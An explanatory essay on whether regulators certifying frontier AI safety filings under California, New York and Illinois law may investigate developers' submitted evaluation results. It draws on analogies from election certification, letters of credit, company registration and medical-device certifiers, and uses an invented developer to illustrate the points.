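# Certifying AI safety attestations: may the regulator look behind submitted evaluation results?

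## What does a regulator certify, and what would it mean to look behind the results?

Companies that train the most capable AI models increasingly have to account to public authorities for the safety of those models. California has required this since January 2026, and comparable laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An *attestation* is a developer's signed statement that a model, a test result or a safety practice is as described. An authority that receives one may simply keep it, or may issue a *certification*, an official declaration that a filing or a model meets stated requirements. The *certifier* is whoever issues that declaration, which is sometimes a private body licensed by the authority. An authority can do either without checking whether the attestation is true. To *look behind a submission* is to examine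 whether the submitted results are true, by demanding records, questioning staff or repeating tests, rather than checking only that the filing is complete.

### An invented filing

Suppose a fictional company, Tarnfield, wants to release a model called T4. It sends a fictional regulator, the Office of AI Safety, a safety framework, a table of test results, a statement about computing power and an officer's signature.

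The framework, which the American laws call a *frontier AI framework*, is the company's published protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. In it, Tarnfield promises to add safeguards before releasing any model that solves more than 20% of a set of hard problems in weapons biology.

The table reports *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Testers give the model a fixed set of tasks under chosen conditions, such as which tools it may use and how many attempts it gets, and score the answers against a key or have experts grade them. The conditions matter because a model that fails on one attempt without tools may succeed on its tenth attempt with them. Tarnfield's row for weapons biology shows 12 of 200 problems solved, or 6%.

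In the *compute declaration*, Tarnfield states how many arithmetic operations it used to train T4. Lawmakers use training compute as a threshold because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It is only a proxy, since a better training method can produce the same capability with fewer operations, but it is far easier to write into a definition than "dangerous". Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, compared with 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. It estimates that only a handful of models exceed the states' threshold today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

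Such a declaration rests on simple arithmetic. Tarnfield ran 30,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 35% of capacity, which comes to about 9.1 × 10^25 operations. It then used another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. The total is about 1.2 × 10^26, so T4 is over the American threshold, but only because of the later stage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to count that stage. A company that left it out, or understated the 35%, could declare itself outside the law altogether. California's legislators seem to have anticipated the problem. Mondaq's *California Moves To Regulate Frontier AI With A Focus On Catastrophic Risk* reports that when the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions,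 it has to consider the "external verifiability" of who falls under them.

Finally, Tarnfield's chief safety officer signs a statement that everything in the filing is accurate. The signature establishes who is responsible if anything in the filing is false, but it adds no information about T4.

No American state requires exactly the package in Tarnfield's envelope, which combines documents that real laws handle separately. In New York, for instance, a company publishes its framework and summaries of its test results on its own website, and every three months it confidentially sends a state office summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

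### Receiving, checking, certifying, investigating

The Office's most limited role is to receive the filing. A clerk logs the date, and the public learns that Tarnfield has filed. Even this can matter legally. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and the office in charge publishes a list of the companies that have filed. But the statement only has to identify the company, its owners and its contact persons, so being on the list does not show that a company's models are safe.

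An official who reviews a filing for completeness checks that it contains everything the law requires. If Tarnfield's framework names four risks and its table covers three, the Office sends the filing back. This review catches careless filings and some that contradict themselves, and it lets the public infer that the required documents exist. It does not detect a *fabricated result*, meaning a reported result that the developer knows nobody obtained, or nobody obtained in the way described. If anything, a fabricated table passes more easily than an honest one, because a developer who makes up numbers can fill in every cell.

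When the Office certifies, it declares that a requirement is met, so what the public learns depends on the requirement. If a developer must submit evaluation results for every risk in its framework, the certificate shows only that the submission is complete. If the model must score below 20%, readers will take the certificate as a finding about T4, whether or not anyone at the Office has tested T4.

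Investigating means that someone from the Office asks for the raw logs of the biology test, interviews the people who ran it, or runs the 200 problems on T4 again. This is the only one of the four acts that can bring the Office information Tarnfield did not choose to send. The public may not hear the outcome, because much of the material is confidential. Investigating also requires legal powers and technical skills that an authority may not have. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the federal agency that advises the White House on telecommunications policy, quotes the policy researcher Alex Engler as saying that many agencies had no authority to subpoena data, code and models, and no technical ability to audit the systems. The state frontier laws came later, but a filing requirement does not by itself give an agency that authority or ability.

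A law can also deter false filings without requiring anyone to certify true ones. New York's law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Under a rule like this, nobody vouches for Tarnfield's 6%. Tarnfield risks a penalty if the figure is a lie, but the size of that risk depends on whether anybody checks.

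### Duty and discretion

Whether the Office has any choice about these acts depends on how the legislature wrote its instructions. A *ministerial duty* is a duty to act once set conditions are met, with no judgement left to the official. *Discretion* is a choice the law leaves to the official about whether or how to act. New York's statute has examples of both. The Office "shall" publish the list of companies that have filed, which is a clear ministerial duty. It "shall review" safety incident reports from developers, but it "may review" those from the public.

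The word "shall" does not settle the matter, though. Reviewing an incident report is compulsory in New York, and doing it still takes judgement. What matters more is the condition that sets off the duty. Consider three versions of the law that Tarnfield's invented Office might work under:

- The Office shall certify a model if the developer has submitted evaluation results for each risk.
- The Office shall certify a model if its evaluation results are below the limit.
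- The Office shall certify a model if it is satisfied that the results are accurate and below the limit.

Under the first wording, an official only checks that the required results are there. Under the last, the official must judge whether the results are accurate, and refusing to look behind them would breach that duty. The middle wording is ambiguous, because "its evaluation results" could mean the results Tarnfield reported or the results T4 actually gets. A developer's lawyer will argue that it means the reported results. That argument has some merit, because a legislature that wanted the Office to run its own tests could have provided for them.

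A statute can also split the two functions, requiring officials to certify a complete filing within a fixed time but allowing them to open an inquiry afterwards. Under such a statute, the Office must accept the results when issuing the certificate but not for any other purpose.

### How much a submitted result counts for

Suppose a former Tarnfield employee sends the Office a log from another run of the same biology test. In that run, T4 had tools and ten attempts per problem, and it solved 58 of the 200 problems (29%), well over the company's own limit. What the Office can do with the log depends on the legal weight of the 6% score that Tarnfield submitted.

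If the submitted result is conclusive, nobody may contradict it with other evidence in that proceeding. The Office must treat 6% as the figure, regardless of the log. Lawyers call this *conclusive effect*. It is always specific to a particular proceeding, so a number that nobody can challenge when the Office decides on registration might still be open to challenge when a prosecutor brings a fraud case.

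A weaker rule is a presumption, under which the Office takes the 6% as true until someone produces enough evidence to rebut it. The log counts as evidence under this rule, and is probably enough unless Tarnfield can explain it. But the burden of proof is on whoever doubts the figure, so the Office would have accepted 6% if the employee had kept quiet.

Tarnfield's position is weakest if its table is treated as ordinary evidence, with no special weight. An official could then give the 6% little weight even without the log, simply because Tarnfield left out how many attempts the model had.

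Under California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system weighs an audit done under the state's standards along with the other evidence. The fact that the audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", in the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Lawyers at the firm Pillsbury thought an earlier version of the bill might let developers use independent certification as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim if the defendant proves it.

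New York's law has a narrower provision. A developer may meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state office has designated. The law then "deems" the developer compliant, but only to the extent that it meets the federal standard. This saves the developer duplicate paperwork without preventing the state from asking whether the developer followed the federal rule.

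How much weight a regulator must give a result is separate from whether it can investigate that result. A regulator that may treat Tarnfield's table as mere evidence, but cannot demand any logs, will usually end up relying on the table. If a regulator must presume the table is correct but has subpoena power, it can look for evidence to rebut the presumption. In practice, the subpoena power would probably matter more than the freedom to discount the table.

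### Paperwork, process or model

Certificates also differ in what they cover. A certificate may concern the paperwork (Tarnfield filed what it had to), the developer's process (Tarnfield follows its framework and has working internal controls), or the model itself (T4 cannot give serious help with a biological weapon). Each can be true while the others are false. A company can follow a poor framework exactly, and a company with chaotic records can produce a harmless model.

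Audits under the new state laws are mostly about process. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must pay for yearly independent audits of their internal controls and of whether they substantially comply with the law, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An auditor could do this work properly and sign off on Tarnfield without testing T4 on a single biology problem. If Tarnfield then advertises T4 as "independently certified", customers will think the model itself was certified. Many disputes over what a certifier should have caught start this way, with the public relying on a claim about the model that no certifier made.

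SB 813 adds auditors to the things a regulator might certify. California will designate *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private assessors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. The state vouches for their competence, but the responsible agency must publish a prominent notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system or model. Legislators evidently expected people to confuse approval of an auditor with approval of a system. They were also more willing to have the state look behind an auditor's paperwork than a developer's. An applicant must give the agency any documents it needs to verify that the application is accurate.

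Looking only at the model can also mislead. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that risk comes from the interaction of models, computing hardware and company governance, so testing one component in isolation can lead to wrong conclusions about the whole. They want auditors to verify developers' claims using non-public information, and they grade audits on four levels by how far the auditor has to take the company's word. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible and that the best current practice is at the lowest. Brundage's institute campaigns for mandatory audits, so he has no obvious reason to understate what auditors can do, which makes the assessment more credible. An auditor who certifies Tarnfield's process today therefore still relies heavily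 on what Tarnfield says.

### No safety certificate so far

In the United States, the frontier AI laws require developers to publish and file documents, but none has an authority certify that a model is safe. New York's provisions on publication, reporting and disclosure do not call for the state office to approve frameworks or models. The nearest thing to a check is a new state research centre at Binghamton University. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the centre will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the office review companies' frameworks. In California, audits remain voluntary, although an executive order of 18 September contemplates placing independent verification organisations (IVOs) on site at frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent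 AI Auditors*.

Federal policy is looser still. The accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and his executive order of 2 June expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. So whether a certifier may look behind the results for American frontier models depends partly on powers that legislators have yet to create.

Congress has plenty of proposals to choose from. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, though she has not introduced the proposal as a bill. It would make executives certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury and require federal approval before high-risk systems are released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). A draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress relies on registered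 outside evaluators instead, and only a federal judge could halt a model (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress, as of early December, on which ideas could become law.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, comes closest to making investigation part of the approval. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to the model and information about its training and safety tests before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy anyway, so users could not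 tell from a model's release alone whether the agency had examined it and found nothing or had run out of time.

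## When does the law oblige a certifier to accept what it is given?

Legislators writing certification rules for AI can draw on older rules for election boards, banks, company registrars and product inspectors, all of whom receive documents that look right but may be false. In each of these fields, the law has at some point required the recipient to accept such documents and left someone else to find out whether they were true.

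### Election boards

After an American election, poll workers in each precinct count the votes and send the county a signed tally, called a return. A county canvassing board then adds up the returns and certifies the totals. The board may check that a return is genuine, meaning that it came from the precinct's officials, but it generally may not ask whether the recorded votes were legal. Nebraska's supreme court held in *State ex rel. Campbell v. Campbell* that a board has no authority to "go behind the returns". Kansas courts had held the same since *Lewis v. Comm'rs of Marshall Co* in 1876. According to an early Kansas decision quoted in *Sharpless v. Buckles*, the board "must count the votes as it finds them", and claims of fraud go to a tribunal for contested elections.

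The difference between a genuine return and a true one is much older than these cases. Miller and Wilder (2024) describe how scribes in seventeenth-century England wrote the result twice on one piece of parchment and cut it apart along a jagged line. A mismatch showed that somebody had forged one of the halves, but matching halves could still record a wrong result, perhaps because the sheriff had helped a friend. English law dealt with wrong results separately, through fines and other penalties.

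American states limited what certifiers could do mainly because certifiers had abused their powers. In 1792, New York let a committee of legislators settle questions about the count by majority vote. The sheriff of Otsego County had delivered its returns after his commission expired, and the committee, voting on party lines, threw out all the county's ballots. That narrowly gave the governorship to George Clinton instead of John Jay. In 1799 the legislature reduced the committee's job to adding up totals that local inspectors had already certified. Florida made a similar change after 1876, when its canvassing board rejected enough ballots to change the state's results for president and governor. According to Miller and Wilder, nineteenth-century courts came to agree that discretion in certifying created opportunities for fraud.

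The leading recent case comes from Georgia. Julie Adams, a Republican appointee to Fulton County's election board, asked for election records shortly before the March 2024 presidential primary. She considered the answer inadequate and voted against certifying the results. In May, after a similar exchange, she abstained. She then asked a court to declare that certification was at her discretion and that she had a right to "full access" to election materials.

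In *Adams v. Fulton County*, the trial judge, McBurney (2024), ruled that Adams had to certify. Georgia's statute says the official in charge "shall" certify by 5 p.m. on the Monday after the election. An official who discovers fraud must still certify, and must report the facts to the district attorney. Adams's lawyers argued that because the fraud provision tells officials to certify the votes "justly", it allowed them to leave out tainted precincts. McBurney read the word as an instruction to follow the statute's other rules, which let a board correct errors in the tabulation but not decide who cheated.

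McBurney also explained why the rule makes sense. Prosecutors and state investigators are better equipped than a county board to establish fraud. Any voter or losing candidate can also challenge the outcome in an election contest, which is held in open court, where the other side can answer the allegations. If a board member leaves votes out because she suspects fraud, the people who cast them get no such hearing. McBurney thought the label "ministerial" mattered less than the parties supposed, because certifying would be compulsory even if it involved some judgement.

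A board with a duty to certify still cannot ignore the numbers. If a precinct reports more votes than voters, the board must investigate and may recount. Such a mismatch is a *trigger*, a defined event or sign of falsity that allows or obliges an authority to investigate. McBurney went further and declared that board members should promptly get other election information they need for their duties, as long as waiting for it does not delay certification.

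In July 2025 a three-judge panel of the state's Court of Appeals upheld the duty to certify but set aside the declaration about information. The opinion, by Pipkin (2025), in *Adams v. Fulton County*, followed a decision that Georgia's Supreme Court had issued a month earlier. The Supreme Court had rejected a rule that would have let board members examine all election documents before certifying, and another that defined certifying as attesting to the results after "reasonable inquiry". It found both incompatible with the statute, which allows document review only when a precinct's vote total is too high, and only for that precinct. Moving votes from one candidate to another without changing the total would therefore not permit a review. The timeline in Democracy Docket's *Georgia Fulton County Certification Challenge II* lists no later ruling in the case.

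The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia appeals court rules election boards must certify results* (2025) reports that at least 19 Georgia board members refused to certify an election between 2020 and 2024. Courts can usually end such refusals quickly with a writ of *mandamus*, an order that compels an official to perform a duty. In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines. Miller and Wilder report that the state's supreme court ordered them to certify it one day after the secretary of state petitioned. One commissioner still voted no, saying he was going by his "gut feeling", but the other two voted to certify.

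In the same month, commissioners in Esmeralda County, Nevada, did look behind the returns. They spent more than seven hours counting all 317 ballots by hand, found that everything matched and certified the results a few hours before the deadline. A hand count was feasible with so few ballots, but Maricopa County, Arizona, had nearly 1.6 million in November 2026, according to KJZZ's *Maricopa County Board of Supervisors certifies 2026 election results* (2026). The argument from speed therefore depends a good deal on how much work a real check would take.

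Some officials who refuse to certify have a better argument than a gut feeling. Republicans in six Colorado counties declined to sign the 2026 midterm results (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). Their refusal did not block certification, which needs only a majority of each county's board. The party in Boulder County explained, "Certification implies confidence, and confidence requires verification." Its representative, David Brown, complained that the board had no power to verify much of the system it was certifying, but he did not claim to have evidence of wrongdoing.

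Brown seems to be right about the board's powers, but the certificate rests on more than the machines' own totals. Before certification, every Colorado county runs a *risk-limiting audit*, in which bipartisan teams read the votes from randomly chosen paper ballots and a state tool compares them with the machines' records. The machines did not produce the ballots, so the audit can catch a machine that miscounts. It does not examine software or the chain of custody, and Boulder's Republicans objected that it covered only races with wide margins.

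Michigan's state board faced a related complaint the same month. Former state senator Patrick Colbeck asked it to audit a sample of voting systems before certifying. According to CBS News' *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifiy midterm electon results* (2026), a board member asked whether he had evidence that votes had been affected, and he replied that he couldn't have any without inspecting the machines. The board certified unanimously, and candidates still had two days to request a recount. Colbeck's reply identified a real difficulty with any rule that requires evidence before an investigation, since sometimes only an investigation can produce that evidence, though nothing in the report suggests that his suspicion was correct.

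Election law partly avoids this difficulty through checks that nobody has to justify, such as random audits and automatic recounts. Arizona recounts any race with a margin of 0.5% or less, so Maricopa County certified its results while already planning to recount a legislative race with a 0.29% margin.

Kansas also makes some exception for blatant fraud. In *Shull v. Board of Commissioners*, the court noted that judges may refuse to compel a canvass of returns that are "grossly and manifestly fraudulent", although it found the evidence in that case too weak. This discretion belongs to the court, so a board that refuses to canvass on its own judgement still has to persuade a judge that it was right.

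### Banks and shipping documents

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents certain documents, such as an invoice and a bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the goods). It lets an exporter ship goods to a stranger abroad without trusting the stranger to pay. Most letters of credit follow rules issued by the International Chamber of Commerce, whose current version took effect in 2007. Under these rules, a bank examines only the documents and has at most five banking days to decide whether they appear on their face to comply. It is not responsible for whether they are accurate or even genuine. But it may refuse payment merely because the invoice describes the goods differently from the letter of credit.

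The New York case *Maurice O'Meara Co. v. National Park Bank* (1925) shows how far the rule goes. The bank doubted that a shipment of newsprint was as strong as the letter of credit specified, and wanted an independent test before paying. The state's highest court held that the bank had no right to insist on one. If the documents described the right paper, the bank had to pay, and a buyer who received bad paper could sue the seller. Judge Benjamin Cardozo dissented. He accepted that a bank has no duty to investigate, but thought the seller should not be able to force it to pay if it had investigated and learned that the goods were not what the documents described.

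Sixteen years later, a lower court in New York moved some way towards Cardozo's position. In *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), the buyer had ordered bristles from a seller in India. He alleged that the seller had filled fifty crates with cow hair and rubbish, obtained a bill of lading that described bristles, and drawn on the letter of credit. The court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and it let the buyer's suit to stop the payment go ahead. The judge distinguished between a dispute over the quality of goods, which does not concern the bank, and a seller who has intentionally shipped none of the goods ordered. If the bank learns of such a fraud before it pays, the seller cannot rely on the documents to claim payment.

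This *fraud exception* is narrow. A buyer who merely suspects fraud cannot use it, and a second bank that has already paid for the documents in good faith can generally still collect. American states have since written the exception into their commercial codes. Under those codes, a bank acting in good faith may pay despite the buyer's allegations unless a court forbids it, so the bank itself never has to investigate.

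English law is stricter about whose fraud excuses a bank from paying. In *United City Merchants v. Royal Bank of Canada* (1983), a loading broker's employee had put a false date on the bill of lading, which made a late shipment look punctual. The seller didn't know. The House of Lords held that the bank should have accepted the false document and paid, because the exception covers only fraud by the party claiming the money.

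One reason for these rules is that exporters will not rely on a promise of payment that a bank can suspend whenever it has doubts. Another is that bank clerks know a lot about invoices but very little about the goods being sold. Buyers can also protect themselves in advance by requiring a certificate from an independent inspection company as one of the documents. The bank will only read the certificate, but if it is genuine, someone other than the seller will have inspected the goods.

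### The British company register

Britain's company registrar also relied on what applicants told it, for much longer than it should have. Under the Companies Act 2006, the registrar must register a company once satisfied that the application meets the Act's requirements, but may accept the applicants' own statement of compliance as sufficient evidence. The certificate of incorporation is then conclusive evidence that the registration complied with the Act. For years Companies House, which runs the register, told the public that it did not verify the accuracy of what companies filed.

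Certificates were given so much weight because people who lend to a company or sign contracts with it need to know that it exists, and they could never be sure if a defect in the original application might undo the registration years later. Courts applied the same reasoning to certificates for loans secured on a company's property. In *Re C. L. Nye Ltd* (1971), a solicitor missed the 21-day deadline for registering a bank's security, then filed it with a wrong date that made it appear to be in time. The registrar issued a certificate, and the Court of Appeal held that it was conclusive, so the security stood even though the court knew the date was wrong.

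That gave lenders finality, but it did nothing to keep false information off the register. Filing false information was a crime, but enforcement was left to prosecutors, who rarely acted. In 2013 a businessman, Kevin Brewer, registered a company that listed the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director, to show how easy it was to file false information. In 2018 the government announced what it described as its first successful prosecution for this offence, and the defendant was Brewer, although others had presumably done more harm.

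The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar a new statutory objective of promoting the accuracy of the register. Since March 2024 Companies House has been able to query filings, reject those that conflict with other information, demand supporting evidence and remove false material. New directors have had to verify their identities since November 2025, and the government gave existing directors a twelve-month transition period.

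The most visible use of these powers so far has been against false addresses. Companies House has removed tens of thousands of registered office addresses, often after somebody complained that a company was using their address without permission. This suggests that the old register contained a lot of false information, though it does not show how much is still there. Addresses are also among the easiest things to check. Verifying a director's identity does not show that the company's accounts are true, and the Act does not require the registrar to audit them. Most of the new powers are discretionary, so the registrar may question a suspicious filing but does not have to investigate every one.

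### Breast implants and the certifier's duty to react

In the EU, the manufacturer of a high-risk medical device needs a certificate from a *notified body*, a private certifier that a national government has designated. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants under this system. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, examined the design file and audited PIP's quality system. TÜV could issue the certificate without testing finished implants.

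PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its file. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide this from the inspectors. TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced them in advance, so PIP's employees could move the drums and prepare the paperwork. In March 2010, after an increase in reports of ruptured implants, inspectors from the French medicines regulator went to the factory and discovered the unapproved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants by then. A court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

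PIP was insolvent, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued in Germany for €40,000, arguing that TÜV should have made unannounced visits, tested implants and examined delivery notes and invoices. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive on medical devices required.

In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15, February 2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body, the certifier under the medical devices directive, had no general duty to make unannounced visits or have products tested, although the directive allowed it to do both. If there is evidence that a device may not comply, however, the certifier must take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate can stand. The court also held that certifiers are there to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when a negligent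 certifier must pay compensation.

Schmitt lost because the German court found no sign of non-compliance that should have prompted TÜV to investigate further. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent, so the same audits led to different results under different national laws.

The European ruling is quite reasonable, but it has the same weakness that Colbeck pointed to in Michigan. A duty to investigate only after a warning sign does little good if the manufacturer controls what the certifier sees. PIP's purchase records might have shown that it was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. Under the ruling, TÜV had no general duty to examine those records, and without them it was less likely to notice a warning sign that would have required it to investigate.

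EU lawmakers dealt with this by making some checks compulsory. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 then required unannounced audits at least once every five years, together with tests on samples of the devices. A determined fraudster might well get through one surprise visit in five years, but manufacturers can no longer count on advance notice, and certifiers no longer need to suspect a problem before testing an implant from the production line.

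### Who investigates instead

Each of these systems supplements acceptance with other safeguards. Georgia has a deadline of a few days, as well as recounts, prosecutors and court contests. Banks also have a deadline and a fraud exception, and the buyer can sue the seller afterwards. British prosecutors could always pursue people who lied to the registrar, and European certifiers had to react to signs that a product was unsafe.

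The alternatives work much better in some fields than in others, seemingly depending on whether someone has both a reason to complain and a way to find the evidence. A losing candidate has a strong reason to contest a result, and there are usually paper ballots to recount. A buyer who is sent cow hair instead of the goods ordered can discover this by opening the crate. Women with PIP implants had a strong reason to care what was in them but no way to see it, and hardly anybody had a reason to check whether the director of an obscure company existed. Legislators later required, or at least allowed, certifiers to investigate for themselves in medical devices and company registration, which is a reason for caution about copying an acceptance rule into AI law.

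## What may American authorities check under the frontier AI laws?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent of Georgia's duty to certify. They don't require any official to accept a developer's test results as correct, so officials are free to express doubts. But the laws give the offices that receive the filings almost no power to check the results. Anyone who wants the results checked will have to rely mainly on state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose general investigative powers are much older and considerably stronger.

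### What developers file

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first, and New York and Illinois copied much of its wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law in full. The table compares what large developers must do under SB 53, the final March 2026 version of New York's RAISE Act, and Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

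| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published by the developer | Framework; transparency report for each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Sent to the state | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and the redacted audit report |
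| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency; the Attorney General also receives incident and audit reports |
| Approval on receipt | None | None | None |
| Express right to demand underlying records | None | None | None for the state; the auditor has one |
| Grounds for redacting published documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same |
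| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a false disclosure statement | Same as New York |

In all three states, developers report test results to the public rather than to an official, and the transparency report only has to summarise them. Tarnfield could leave out its 6% and write that T4 stayed below the company's limit for weapons biology. Illinois asks for these summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That should make reports easier to compare, but it doesn't show where the claims came from.

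The laws also do not require developers to keep their raw test data. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, but no provision covers test logs. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and to keep the records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The version she negotiated does not include this requirement. An investigator who asks for the logs two years after a test may therefore find that the developer has lawfully deleted them.

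### When a reported result breaks the law

California, Illinois and New York all ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. All three also prohibit large developers from misstating whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban isn't limited to filings, so a false claim in a blog post could also violate it.

The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. Suppose T4 solved 29% of the biology problems, but a bug in Tarnfield's scoring script marked most of the correct answers wrong. If Tarnfield had checked the script with ordinary care, the exception probably protects it. If nobody checked, even though T4 had apparently done much worse than the company's previous model, Tarnfield was honest but careless and could owe a penalty. The ban doesn't mention intent, so an attorney general would not have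 to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

Legally, a fabricated result is the easy case, because nobody invents a number in good faith. To win a penalty over Tarnfield's 6%, an attorney general would have to prove that:

- Tarnfield meets the revenue and compute thresholds for a large frontier developer.
- It made a statement about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk.
- The statement was false or misleading.
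- The falsehood was material, meaning important enough to matter.

The ban covers every frontier developer, but the penalties apply only to large ones, so a smaller company that fabricates results breaks the law without facing a fine under it. The laws also don't cover false statements unrelated to catastrophic risk. A score on weapons biology plainly concerns that risk, since the laws' definition includes expert-level help with biological weapons. A score on a mathematics test would not, and a compute figure might not.

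Falsity is the hardest element to prove. If nobody ran the biology test, the 6% is false even if T4 would have scored 6%, because Tarnfield reported a test that never happened. But proving that nobody ran it takes computer logs, timestamps or a witness, and Tarnfield holds most of this evidence. The former employee's log does not prove that the 6% is false. It shows 29% on a run with tools and ten attempts, so a score of 6% on a single attempt without tools could also be genuine. If it is, the attorney general would have to argue that the table was misleading because readers would take 6% as a fair measure of what T4 can do, and Tarnfield would reply that it never claimed the figure was such a measure.

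None of the laws defines "materially". The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a securities case, that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. If courts apply that test to these laws, reporting 6% instead of 7% would hardly matter, but reporting 6% instead of 29% would, because 29% is over Tarnfield's own limit.

The case is harder if an engineer invents the figure and managers publish it without knowing. The English judges in *United City Merchants* excused a seller who didn't know about someone else's false date. But American courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees know, so Tarnfield might struggle to show good faith. It would also have to explain why nobody reviewed the engineer's work.

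Even a developer that loses in court won't pay much. New York's March amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, which left them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the smallest revenue that makes a developer "large". Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

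### New York's office and its rules

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae reported. In announcing the law, the governor promised an office that "will assess large frontier developers" (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). The Act uses the word "assessed" only for the fees that developers pay towards the office's costs.

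DIGIT's own power to punish concerns the disclosure statement that large developers need to operate in the state. If a company gives false information in it, DIGIT may hold a hearing and impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that the company fails to correct it. At such hearings, New York's administrative procedure law generally lets the presiding officer subpoena witnesses and documents. But a hearing on Tarnfield's statement would be about who owns the company or where its offices are. The Act doesn't require a declaration of compliance, although Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) described the filing as one. Being able to challenge such a declaration would be much more useful. Each company must also name a contact who is "responsible for receiving inquiries" from DIGIT, but the Act doesn't require the contact to answer them.

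DIGIT might be able to give itself stronger powers by making rules. The Act lets it adopt rules to implement the law "as needed" and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The Act gives examples, such as requiring developers to send in their frameworks, and states that the list is not exhaustive. Morrison Foerster calls this authority broad. The disclosure statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", although a court might read that phrase narrowly because a list of names, addresses and owners follows it.

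A rule that made large developers file the logs behind their published results would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge, since it is a reporting requirement about safety. The Attorney General could also enforce it, because she or he can sue a developer that fails to transmit a document required under the Act. A rule that let DIGIT's staff enter a company's offices, question its engineers or run tests on its models would be much harder to defend, because these powers go beyond reporting and New York's agencies have only the powers that the legislature gives them, expressly or by necessary implication. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down restrictions on indoor smoking because a health council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature, which had repeatedly failed to agree on them.

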